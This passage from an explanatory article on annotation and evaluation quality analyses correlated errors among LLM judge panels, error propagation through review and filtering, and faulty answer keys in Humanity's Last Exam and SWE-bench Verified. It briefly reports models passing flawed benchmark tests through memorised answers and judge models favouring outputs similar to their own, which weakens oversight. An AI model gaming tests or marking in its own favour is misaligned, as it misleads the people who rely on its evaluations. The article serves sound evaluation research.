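| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.68 |

A panel that included Claude Sonnet 4 might offset a little of the other judges' preference for longer answers, although its −0.12 reflects a net difference of only six pairs out of 50. This opposing preference disappeared when the judges reasoned step by step first. All five judges favor formatted answers, so averaging their scores would not cancel that bias. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the five chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators (one of them Soumik). Soumik scored the judges one at a time and didn't test averaging,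 so the figures show only how much cancellation is possible.

### Nine judges on the same items

Kohli's experiment directly tests how much a mixed panel gains. The nine judges, from seven companies, were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic), Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google), Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout (Meta), Qwen3-32B (Alibaba), Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They labelled 1,000 items from each of the three parts of ChaosNLI, and Kohli treated the most common of the 100 human labels on each item as correct. A fourth test used 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a preference benchmark with a fixed answer key.

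To predict how well independent judges would perform, Kohli recorded how often each judge gave each label for each correct answer. For ChaosNLI, Kohli kept separate counts for items with low, medium and high human disagreement. A simulation then drew each judge's vote independently at random from these frequencies and took the majority.

| | MNLI | SNLI | Story items | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
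| Effective number of raters | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the nine-judge majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted accuracy if judges were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The judges were unanimous on 319 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. A developer who let unanimous labels skip review would accept all of these wrong labels. In about half of the 51 cases, the judges wrongly decided that the statement contradicted the text, although contradiction was the right answer for only 16.5% of all items.

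Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. Of the 51 items, 36 came from the third with the most human disagreement, and on average 35% of people had given the panel's answer. When nine judges share a minority reading of an ambiguous sentence, the calculation counts nine correlated errors. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective raters on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and RewardBench, which has a fixed answer key, gave the lowest figure of all.

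Using judges from different companies made their errors only slightly less correlated. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each company, the seven judges counted as 1.93 effective raters, which was fewer than the full panel provided, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

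The MNLI figure stayed between 2.15 and 2.18 when the prompt wording, the label order or the randomness of the models' sampling changed. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the figure to 1.94 and reduced the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. Kohli attributes this to the models sharing lines of reasoning as well as conclusions, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

Other ways of combining the votes didn't help much either. Kohli weighted judges by their measured accuracy and, separately, used the Dawid-Skene algorithm, which estimates raters' error rates from the labels alone. On every dataset, each method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted if judges erred independently. A third method, which gave less weight to judges whose errors duplicated others', closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain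 majority vote on the story items. Dropping a judge sometimes worked better than reweighting. On MNLI, accuracy rose when any one of six judges was removed from the panel of nine, and it rose by 1.3 points without Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Kohli also estimated that human panels have between 4.0 and 5.8 effective raters on the same items, about twice the figure for the models. Two features of the method weaken this comparison. Kohli simulated each panel by drawing ten labels at random from the 100 on each item, instead of following the same people across items, which erases any habits that a particular annotator carries from one item to the next. The answer key was also the most common label among those same 100 people, so no wrong label could be more popular with them than the right one, whereas all nine judge models could be wrong together.

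### Larger and newer panels

Kohli's judges date from 2024 and 2025, but later experiments found much the same pattern. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 judges on the same three datasets and found 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective raters. A different set of 32 judges, rating online comments for toxicity, amounted to 1.68 effective raters.

The number depends on what the developer wants from the panel. Li and colleagues also estimated how many randomly chosen people per item would reproduce the split of human opinion as accurately as the 32 judges did, and got 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4. They project that even an unlimited supply of similar judges would match no more than about four people. A measure of how varied the judges' departures from human opinion were gave higher figures, from 4.2 to 6.5. But variety doesn't guarantee accuracy, since judges can depart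 from the human answer in many directions and still be far from it on average. For a developer who needs one correct label per pair, the relevant figures are those near two.

Li and colleagues had more success choosing judges than adding them. They began with the five or seven most accurate judges and swapped out at most two. On all four datasets, some swap raised the majority's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points while raising the measure of variety by 25% to 56%. The judges they removed ranked in the top six for individual accuracy, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. A weaker judge with different faults can therefore help a panel more than a strong judge that duplicates another. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, since the researchers chose and scored the panels on the same labelled items.

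Asking one model several times is the cheapest way to form a panel, but also among the least useful. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested this on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which the worse answer has some superficial appeal. Repeated verdicts from the same Qwen3 model had error correlations between 0.94 and 0.97, and those from MiniMax models between 0.66 and 0.71. The usual formula, which assumes independent errors, mispredicted the accuracy of these juries by a median of 7.8 percentage points, while a formula that allowed for the correlation was off by only 0.8. Five votes from the smallest Qwen3 model raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, but this is weaker evidence of the harm from shared errors than it appears, because the model starts below chance on a two-option task and the jury theorem wouldn't promise any gain. Juries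 that mixed model families were also less accurate than the independence formula predicted.

Judges with different designs can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this with two "decision models", which assign probabilities to a fixed list of answers and write no reasoning. The study took the 12 most confident errors of one decision model, Jev, from each of seven datasets and gave the same items to GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. These three judges repeated Jev's exact wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%. If their errors were independent of Jev's, the expected rate would be about 50%, given how often each judge gave that answer on comparable items. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the judges repeated 86.5% of the confident errors, compared with an expected 48%. Higher-priced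 models from the same three companies still repeated 95% of Jev's confident errors, though the study didn't include the companies' flagship models. A jury's median verdict did not significantly beat the jury's most accurate member in any condition.

Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items that several people had rated, 62 were on items where those people disagreed. The judges also used rubrics that the researchers had written, while the human raters had used each dataset's original instructions. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions missing from the rubrics. If so, the shared errors came partly from incomplete rubrics, which changing the models would not fix.

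### Why models resemble one another

Two earlier studies looked for the same pattern across hundreds of models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used published answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards. On HELM, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

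Kim and colleagues found that models shared more errors if they came from the same company or used the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. A company name is an imperfect guide to a model's origins. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

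Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of similarity called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement) that separates shared mistakes from agreement due to accuracy. It has the same form as kappa:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The observed agreement c_obs is the probability that two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random according to its own stated probabilities, averaged over questions. The agreement expected from independent models is

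c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)u

Here p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models assign to the right answer, and u is the average of 1/(number of options − 1).

Suppose two fully confident models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. The agreement expected by chance, c_exp, is then 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. CAPA is 0 if the models are independent and 1 if they give the same wrong answers on the same questions. If they fail on the same questions but always choose different wrong options, observed agreement is 0.80 and CAPA is 0.42, while a plain correlation of errors would still be 1. Whether judges choose the same wrong answer matters in a panel because wrong votes split across several options are less likely to outvote the right one.

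Goel and colleagues then had nine judge models mark written answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of its smaller sibling Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, marks still correlated with similarity for all nine judges, at between 0.35 and 0.65. Kim and colleagues describe a simple mechanism that could produce this pattern. They counted an answer as right whenever it matched the judge's own answer, so any mistake the two models shared passed as correct. Using a judge from another company therefore doesn't guarantee neutral marks.

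Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those in its band from other developers. CAPA was higher in the more accurate bands, meaning that those models' mistakes were more alike. If the trend continues, judge models will make more similar mistakes just as people find it harder to check their work.

These results call for caution because the judges were open-weight models from 2024 and the similarity scores came from multiple-choice questions. Some wrong options on such questions are more plausible than others, so random guessing is too low a baseline. Errors in the answer keys could also create part of the rise in similarity with capability, because good models would all give the true answer and be marked wrong. The later panels suggest that the problem isn't confined to old models or multiple-choice tests, but they can't show how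 much of the rise is real.

### When a panel is worth having

The most optimistic evidence comes from *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues at the AI company Cohere, 2024). The paper compared a panel of three small models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, with GPT-4 on several tasks. On three sets of factual questions, the panel's kappa with human judgement was 0.763, 0.906 and 0.867, while GPT-4's was 0.627, 0.841 and 0.830. The panel's ranking of chatbots was also closer to the public's, and the panel cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4.

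Kohli describes this study as comparing a panel with the average judge, but the paper also reports each judge's results separately. The panel beat every individual judge in the chatbot rankings and on two of the three question sets, where it led the best judge by only 0.014 and 0.004. It narrowly lost to Haiku on the third set.

Unlike most preference judges, the judges in the question sets were given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the model's answer contained it. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) gives a reason to think this matters. Zhou and Lin made some factual claims false by changing a number or a name, then asked three small models to judge a mix of true and false claims. Without references, the judges tended to miss the same false claims, with error correlations of 0.40 for numbers and 0.37 for names. All three judges accepted 16% of the altered numbers that GPT-4o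 could detect, about three times the rate expected if their errors were independent. When the same judges received a trusted source for each claim, they never unanimously accepted a false one.

Checking an altered number against its source is easy, so Zhou and Lin also tested the judges on scientific claims that published abstracts contradicted. All three judges accepted 10 of these 190 claims without references and none with references, although some correlation between their errors remained. Gaps in knowledge that all the judges shared seem to explain much of the original problem. In such cases, a developer gains more by giving the panel new evidence than by adding judges with the same gaps.

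A panel also protects against a bad choice of judge. The majority vote of Kohli's nine judges scored 72.0% on MNLI, which barely matched the best judge but beat the judges' average of about 67.5%. Choosing the best judge requires an answer key, and the best judge on one task may not be the best on another. Qwen3-32B was the most accurate on MNLI, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 led on SNLI and RewardBench. A panel may well be the safer choice for a developer who has no trusted sample for comparing judges.

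Measuring φ also requires an answer key. The key can be fairly small, since Kohli's estimates settled after about 200 to 300 items. With a trusted sample of that size, the developer could identify clearly weak judges and see whether the others err on the same items. But if the people who label that sample share the judges' biases, the panel may look more independent than it is.

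## How errors pass from one layer to the next

A panel collects several labels for a pair and then combines them. In review, one rater's label goes to another rater, who may accept or change it. Reviewers accept some wrong labels and change some right ones. If they change enough right ones, review adds more errors than it removes.

### What one review does

Suppose each pair has two options, so that rejecting a label flips it to the other option. Let e be the share of labels that are wrong before the review, d the reviewer's catch rate and f the false rejection rate. The reviewer leaves e(1 − d) wrong labels in place and turns (1 − e)f right labels into wrong ones. The new error rate is

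e′ = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

In the running example, e is 0.2. A reviewer who catches 70% of the wrong labels and rejects 10% of the right ones lowers the error rate to 14%. The developer might hire more reviewers with the same rates to check the results again, but further checks soon stop lowering the error rate by much.

| | Wrong before | Wrong labels missed | Right labels flipped | Wrong after |
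|---|---|---|---|---|
| First review | 2,000 | 600 | 800 | 1,400 |
| Second review | 1,400 | 420 | 860 | 1,280 |
| Third review | 1,280 | 384 | 872 | 1,256 |

The third review costs another 10,000 judgements and removes 24 errors. The error rate stops changing when the reviewer corrects as many labels as they spoil, so that ed = (1 − e)f. Solving for e gives the limit

e* = f / (d + f)

which is 0.1/0.8, or 12.5%. Each review multiplies the distance from this limit by 1 − d − f, here 0.2, so most of the improvement comes from the first one.

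Review makes the data worse when the initial error rate is below the limit. If the annotators had made only 500 errors, the same reviewer would fix 350 of them but flip 950 of the 9,500 correct labels, raising the error rate from 5% to 11%. With a catch rate of 70%, the reviewer would have to reject fewer than 3.7% of the correct labels to improve the data, so more accurate annotators need reviewers who reject fewer correct labels.

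The reviewer's log would show 1,300 rejections, with nothing to indicate that 73% of them replaced a right label with a wrong one.

### What happens to a rejected label

When a rejection flips the label, the final label is always the reviewer's choice, and the annotator's choice matters only if it influences the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer ignores the existing label and is wrong on 20% of pairs. That reviewer has a catch rate of 80% and a false rejection rate of 20%. The error rate after review is 20% regardless of how accurate the first labels were, so the developer has paid for first labels that don't affect the result.

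Other rules make better use of the same reviewer. A developer could send each rejected pair to a new annotator who doesn't see the earlier verdicts, or drop the pair. The table assumes the original reviewer (d = 0.7, f = 0.1) and a new annotator who is right 80% of the time, independently of everyone else.

| Treatment of rejected labels | Starting at 20% wrong | Starting at 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|
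| Flip the label | 14.0% | 11.0% |
| Ask a new annotator | 10.4% | 4.1% |
| Drop the pair | 7.7% | 1.7% |

Dropping pairs gives the lowest error rate, but a developer starting from 20% loses 2,200 pairs, 800 of which had correct labels. Those 800 are unlikely to be a random sample, since reviewers probably reject correct labels most often on difficult or unusual pairs.

Some pipelines flip labels even though they weren't designed to. On Meta's platform, a rejected annotation went back to its original annotator with feedback. If a task has only two options, an annotator who accepts the feedback must choose the other one. With more than two options, a reviewer can also replace one wrong label with another. If a fifth of the replacements for wrong labels were also wrong, the first review in the running example would leave 1,680 errors instead of 1,400.

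The calculation also assumes that every reviewer has the same chance of catching every error. On that assumption, a second reviewer would catch 70% of the errors that the first one missed. But those errors got past a reviewer once, so they are probably harder to see than the ones already corrected.

### When every layer has the same blind spot

Suppose 1,000 of the 2,000 wrong labels look right to every reviewer because the reviewers share the annotators' preference for long answers. A reviewer catches 70% of the other 1,000 but still rejects 10% of the 8,000 right labels. After the review, there are 1,000 errors that no reviewer can see, 300 that the reviewer missed and 800 that the reviewer introduced. The total is 2,100, compared with 2,000 before the review. A second review raises it to 2,120, and further reviews bring it towards 2,125.

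This calculation overstates how much the reviewers help, because a bias that makes wrong labels look right should also make right labels on similar pairs look wrong. If the annotators had labelled another 500 such pairs correctly and the reviewer flipped all of them, one review would leave 2,550 errors.

An auditor with the same bias underestimates the error rate. If the auditor makes no other mistakes, they recognise 1,100 of the 2,100 wrong labels and report an error rate of 11%, when the true rate is 21%. The next table shows what this auditor would find if the reviewers were more careful.

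| | Wrong labels | Wrong labels the auditor recognises |
|---|---|---|
| Before review | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| After review, with 10% of right labels rejected | 2,100 | 1,100 |
| After review, with 2% of right labels rejected | 1,460 | 460 |
| After a review that is perfect apart from the bias | 1,000 | 0 |

With a false rejection rate of 2%, the auditor would report that the review had cut errors by more than half, but the true reduction would be 27%. If the reviewers were perfect apart from the bias, the auditor would report no errors, even though one label in ten would be wrong. Auditing more labels would only make the wrong figure more precise. To correct it, the developer needs evidence from someone who doesn't share the bias.

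The review also changes the mix of errors. With 2% false rejections, it raises the shared bias's share of the wrong labels from half to 68%, because the reviewer removes mostly scattered errors and leaves the clustered ones. Clustered errors do more harm to a reward model.

### How a filter concentrates errors

A filter that drops items can make a dataset worse even if it never changes a label. Its effect depends on how often it drops wrong labels compared with right ones. If d and f are the shares of wrong and right labels that it drops, then

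(wrong / right) after = (wrong / right) before × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

The error rate falls if d is greater than f and rises if f is greater than d.

Developers of difficult tests often use a filter with a very poor ratio. They want questions that current models can't answer, so they drop every question that a model gets "right", meaning that its answer matches the answer key. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys, and a model answers 60% of the sound questions correctly. The filter drops 540 sound questions. It keeps all 100 faulty ones, because correct answers don't match wrong keys and, in this example, the model's mistakes don't either. The share of questions with wrong keys rises from 10% of the original 1,000 to 21.7% of the remaining 460.

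More accurate models concentrate the errors more. If the model answers 90% of the sound questions correctly, 53% of the remaining questions are faulty. That share rises to 92% if the model answers 99% correctly. The effect is weaker if the model sometimes makes the same mistake as the author of the key. If it gives the same wrong answer as the key on 20 of the 100 faulty questions, the filter drops those too, and 18.2% of the remaining questions are faulty.

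The opposite filter keeps only the questions on which the model and the key agree. In the last example, it would keep 540 sound questions and 20 faulty ones, an error rate of 3.6%. The model would share every remaining error, so checking the set again with the same model would find nothing wrong.

Preference data carry the same risk. If a developer looks for difficult pairs by selecting those where a good reward model disagrees with the label, the selection will also include a large share of the dataset's mislabeled pairs.

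### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing models. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI collected its 2,500 expert-level questions from outside contributors. Its answer keys are labels that passed through both a model filter and human review.

In *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a question went to human review only if leading models failed it. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions. Human reviewers then examined these in two rounds, but the organisers did not expect them to fully verify an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

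This filter could concentrate errors. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong answer keys and all 2,100 passed the filter, they would make up 16% of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers. This is a rough estimate, and the real figure could be quite different because some attempts were probably revisions of the same question. But the filter was more likely to keep questions with wrong keys, and a reviewer with five minutes had little chance of finding a subtle error in an unfamiliar specialty.

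Phan and colleagues estimated from the organisers' own audits of 200 questions that experts disagreed with the benchmark's answer keys 15.4% of the time. A targeted check of biology, chemistry and health questions found 18% disagreement, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count against a question.

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, had already reported a higher figure. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and found that published research contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers. FutureHouse suspected that the incentives for contributors caused the errors.

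These rates measure different things. Published papers can be wrong, experts can disagree about a sound answer, and the increase from 18% to 25% came entirely from a change in the counting rule. But even the lowest estimate is high for a benchmark that developers use to compare models whose scores differ by a few percentage points.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts judged each question, answer and reference solution separately, while several models attempted each question eight times. Alibaba's own experts then approved 668 questions unchanged. For questions that seemed repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, models suggested others, and Alibaba's experts chose the final version. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The team couldn't determine whether the remaining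 689 were valid.

Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the reference solution, which doesn't affect a model's score, so not every revision corresponds to a wrong answer. In the published scores, most of the models tested gained about 26% as much on the whole set as on the questions where Zhai and colleagues had changed the question or the answer. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, roughly a quarter of the text-only questions had such a change.

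The scores also fit the idea that the model filter had let these questions in because they were faulty. The table shows accuracy on text-only questions for five of the models.

| Model | Revised questions, original version | Revised questions, corrected version | Whole set, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 49% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% | 50% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 52% | 43% |
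| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8% | 47% | 36% |
| Grok 4.1 | 8% | 43% | 29% |

Before the corrections, the models scored much lower on these questions than on the benchmark as a whole. Afterwards they scored higher on them, although for Gemini the difference was under one point. One would expect the faulty questions to be easier than the sound ones once corrected, because a wrong answer key could get an easy question through the original filter, which sound questions passed only by being hard.

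The size of the gain is less certain, because models helped with both the checking and the repairs. As with Skywork's gold labels, the new answer keys may contain mistakes that models share. This is possible even though experts made the final decisions and Alibaba's own Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained no more than its competitors.

One published correction may be a false rejection. In speculative decoding, one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was what share of the draft the second model should accept if both are the same model. The original key was "less than 1", because graphics chips can produce slightly different numbers when they do the same calculation in different ways. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, arguing that the original confused the algorithm with its implementation. But an engineer who ran this test might well see a rate just below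 1, so the better answer depends on whether the question is about theory or practice.

Reviewers could also reach a verdict more often in some subjects than in others. Among the questions that failed the first check, they judged 37% of the mathematics answers and 38% of the biology and medicine answers wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they marked roughly two thirds to three quarters of the answers as uncertain. A low count of proven errors in these subjects would therefore be weak evidence that the answer keys are right.

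The benchmark's makers later issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions, and gives the set a 10% weight in the company's overall index of model ability. A judge model marks each answer against the key, so any wrong key can still cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. Making a set smaller improves it only if the selection drops wrong keys more often than correct ones. Keeping only the questions that strong models answer in line with the key would do this, but it would also discard the hardest questions with correct keys and keep any mistakes that the models share with the key.

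Selecting questions that models fail doesn't always fill a benchmark with wrong answer keys. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) also looked for model failures when building *Humanity's First Exam*, but only on tasks that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. A reviewer can check such an answer in seconds. The top five models match the key 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, so few keys can be wrong unless the models make the same errors as the key.

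### SWE-bench Verified

Human reviewers can also miss faults that become visible only after models improve. SWE-bench is a benchmark of programming problems taken from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the project's code, then writes a fix, which automated tests accept or reject. Like a human reviewer, the tests have a catch rate and a false rejection rate.

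OpenAI knew that some of these tests were unfair and organised a review in 2024. Three software engineers independently examined each of 1,699 problems, and the 500 kept after the review became SWE-bench Verified. Developers widely used this set to measure progress until OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why it stopped.

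OpenAI chose 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required specific implementation details and so rejected other working solutions. In 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

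One problem asked for a program to read type hints, which are notes in Python code about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentioned that name, so a working solution that used any other name would fail. Another problem came from a change that fixed three bugs. The description mentioned only one, but the tests checked all three.

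The 59.4% figure covers only problems that a strong model often failed, where faulty tests are more likely, so it isn't the error rate for all 500. If the other 362 problems were sound, the overall rate would be 16.4%. That is a minimum for faults of any kind, because the audit was likely to miss tests that accept wrong solutions. A model would tend to pass those tests consistently, which would keep the problems out of the sample.

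The three original engineers may have shared a disadvantage. A test that requires a particular function name looks reasonable beside the original programmer's fix, which uses that name, until someone writes a different fix that works. By 2026 the auditors could use a capable model's repeated failures to decide where to look. They were also a larger group, backed by a second team, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference mattered.

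Faulty tests can reward a model for having seen the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible to solve from the description. The tests for one problem required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't require. According to the model's written reasoning, the parameter had probably appeared around version 4.1 of the software, which suggests that the model remembered the project's release notes. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of some original problems or fixes from memory. Passing a faulty problem's tests may show only that a model has learned the tests' peculiarities.

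The word "Flawed" now appears at the top of Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group's page of results for the benchmark.

### Errors in a longer pipeline

In the pipelines described so far, each layer examines the same items, but in some projects each stage works on material that the previous stage produced. In *Dropping the Baton?*, Li, Manns and colleagues (2019) traced mistakes through such a pipeline with 325 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers had to identify the target of a fictional terrorist attack, the New York Stock Exchange, from ten relevant intelligence reports and five deliberately misleading ones.

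The pipeline had five steps. Workers rated the reports for relevance, extracted facts from the relevant ones, sorted the facts by possible target, chose the likeliest target and wrote an account of the plot. Three workers judged each item in the rating, sorting and choosing steps. In the extraction and writing steps, one worker did the task and another reviewed it. To distinguish errors made in a step from errors carried over from earlier steps, the researchers ran the steps once with correct input they had prepared and once with the previous workers' output.

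When each worker saw one report at a time, the majority vote in the first step kept seven of the ten relevant reports and two of the misleading ones. It dropped the only report about the stock exchange, so the right answer was no longer among the options, and the workers eventually chose an apartment address that the terrorists had used. The final account contained one of the six key facts, whereas writers who received correct input included all six.

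Li and colleagues describe three ways in which earlier mistakes affected later steps. Some carried forward unchanged, as when missing reports led to missing facts. Others caused new mistakes, as when workers built profiles of possible targets out of irrelevant facts. Later workers sometimes removed earlier mistakes by accident, because they found nothing to connect an irrelevant fact with the attack. Most workers assumed that the material they received was correct.

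Giving workers more context improved the first step but didn't prevent later errors. Workers who saw three reports at a time found nine of the ten relevant ones. Those who saw all 15 found all ten, but also kept four of the five misleading ones. Both groups kept the report about the stock exchange, but the workers in the next step failed to extract any facts about the exchange from it, so the pipeline lost the answer. In the version where workers saw everything at once, the final writer and reviewer built on each other's invented details and produced a long, partly imaginary story.

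Later steps also introduced losses of their own. In the extraction step, workers recovered only about half of the key facts. Those who received the incomplete set of reports recovered more than those who received the correct set, and most mistakes on the reports both groups read were new. The experiment used one mystery and few workers at each step, and the researchers set low recruitment requirements, so its error rates wouldn't carry over to preference labels.

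However, the loss of the stock exchange report doesn't depend on those rates. Later workers could discard an irrelevant report, but they couldn't recover a relevant one that never reached them. The same problem arises when a developer drops rejected pairs from a dataset. An auditor can find wrong labels that the filter kept by sampling the remaining pairs, but must also sample the discarded pairs to find correct labels that it removed.

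## Judging afresh or checking an answer already given

The reviewers in the previous calculations could all see the label they were checking. A developer could instead hide the label and ask a second rater to judge the pair from scratch. This blind repetition takes as much work as the first judgement. Review is usually quicker, and a reviewer who starts from good work can improve it. But the visible label can act as an anchor, an answer people stay close to because they saw it first. An anchored reviewer accepts errors they wouldn't have made alone, so two people who would have made unrelated mistakes begin to make the same ones.

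*Quality control mechanisms for crowdsourcing* (Hansen, Schone and colleagues, 2013) compares the two designs at FamilySearch, a genealogy organisation whose volunteers transcribe historical records. In the first, two volunteers transcribe the same record independently and an arbitrator settles their differences. In the second, called peer review, one volunteer transcribes the record and another reviews the result. Peer review requires one fewer transcription per record. Independent transcription shows where errors are likely, because the two volunteers disagree there, but an arbitrator who looks only at disagreements misses any mistake that both volunteers made.

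The running example shows how much anchoring can matter. The first annotators label 80% of the 10,000 pairs correctly. A blind second annotator is also right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. An anchored reviewer accepts the visible label without thinking half the time and otherwise judges as well as the blind annotator, and so catches 40% of wrong labels and rejects 10% of right ones. The careful reviewer from the earlier calculations also rejects 10% of right labels but catches 70% of wrong ones. In each case, a third annotator, who is independently right 80% of the time, settles disputes without seeing either verdict.

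| | Blind annotator | Anchored reviewer | Careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which the two raters agree | 6,800 | 8,400 | 7,800 |
| Agreed labels that are wrong | 400 | 1,200 | 600 |
| Disputed pairs | 3,200 | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| Wrong labels after the third annotator | 1,040 | 1,520 | 1,040 |
| Judgements bought | 23,200 | 21,600 | 22,200 |

The careful reviewer does as well as blind repetition while using 1,000 fewer judgements. The anchored reviewer leaves almost 50% more errors, because 1,200 wrong labels never come into dispute. A developer who looks only at the second rater's verdicts can easily miss anchoring, since 80% of them are right whether that rater is blind or anchored. Anchoring also raises agreement from 68% to 84%, and a developer who put 84% into the formula for independent raters would estimate their accuracy at 91%.

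Visible review is therefore the better choice if seeing the earlier answer helps people judge it, but the worse one if it mostly lets them skip judging.

### Shared transcription on Zooniverse

Zooniverse is a website where volunteers help with research, for example by naming the animals in photographs. Its projects normally collect several independent answers and merge them. Blickhan, Krawczyk and colleagues (2019) tested whether this method suited handwritten letters from a nineteenth-century anti-slavery collection in *Individual vs. Collaborative Methods of Crowdsourced Transcription*.

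From January to September 2018, the site divided logged-in volunteers between two versions of the project. In the individual version, they transcribed each line without seeing anyone else's text. In the collaborative version, they could open earlier transcriptions of a line and submit one unchanged, edit it, or write their own. In both versions, software merged the submissions word by word and closed a line once an average of three volunteers agreed on each word.

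An expert then transcribed 19 pages from five of the letters. The collaborative text was closer to the expert's on 14 pages and the individual text on four, with one tie. The collaborative group also finished the set in about ten months. The individual group had slightly more members but was less than half done by then.

Volunteers who opened an earlier transcription submitted it unchanged about 80% of the time. They may have been anchored, or most of the earlier transcriptions may have been right. In the collaborative version, a line could reach the required agreement after one person typed it and two others accepted it, so the agreement score was weaker evidence there. The result is persuasive because of the expert's text, which didn't depend on what the volunteers had shown each other.

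The evidence is still fairly weak. Blickhan and colleagues report a p-value of 0.02 from a one-sided test, but the usual two-sided test would give about 0.04. Both tests treat pages of the same letter as independent. Volunteers who hadn't logged in all went to the individual version, so the groups may have differed in experience. On two of the three pages with the largest gaps, many individual volunteers had skipped the small or crowded lines, and on the third a technical fault left the individual version blank. However, when the researchers removed these three pages, the advantage of collaboration remained and became statistically clearer.

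One likely reason for the advantage is that a suggested reading of bad handwriting is easy to check. A volunteer who can't decipher a word may recognise it at once when someone proposes "emancipation", because they can compare the suggestion with the strokes on the page. A preference label such as "Answer B is better" gives a reviewer much less to compare, because it doesn't identify anything in either answer that would confirm or refute it.

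A layer can also pass on evidence instead of a verdict. The University of Michigan's *Reviewing evidence improves crowdworkers' misinformation judgments, reduces partisan bias* (2023) describes an experiment in which liberal and conservative raters judged 374 news articles. Some searched for evidence themselves, others reviewed links the first group had found, and others did no research. Both kinds of research reduced partisan disagreement, but raters who searched for themselves came closest to journalists' assessments. Links chosen by someone else may pass on that person's blind spots, even without a verdict.

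### Reading an opposing argument

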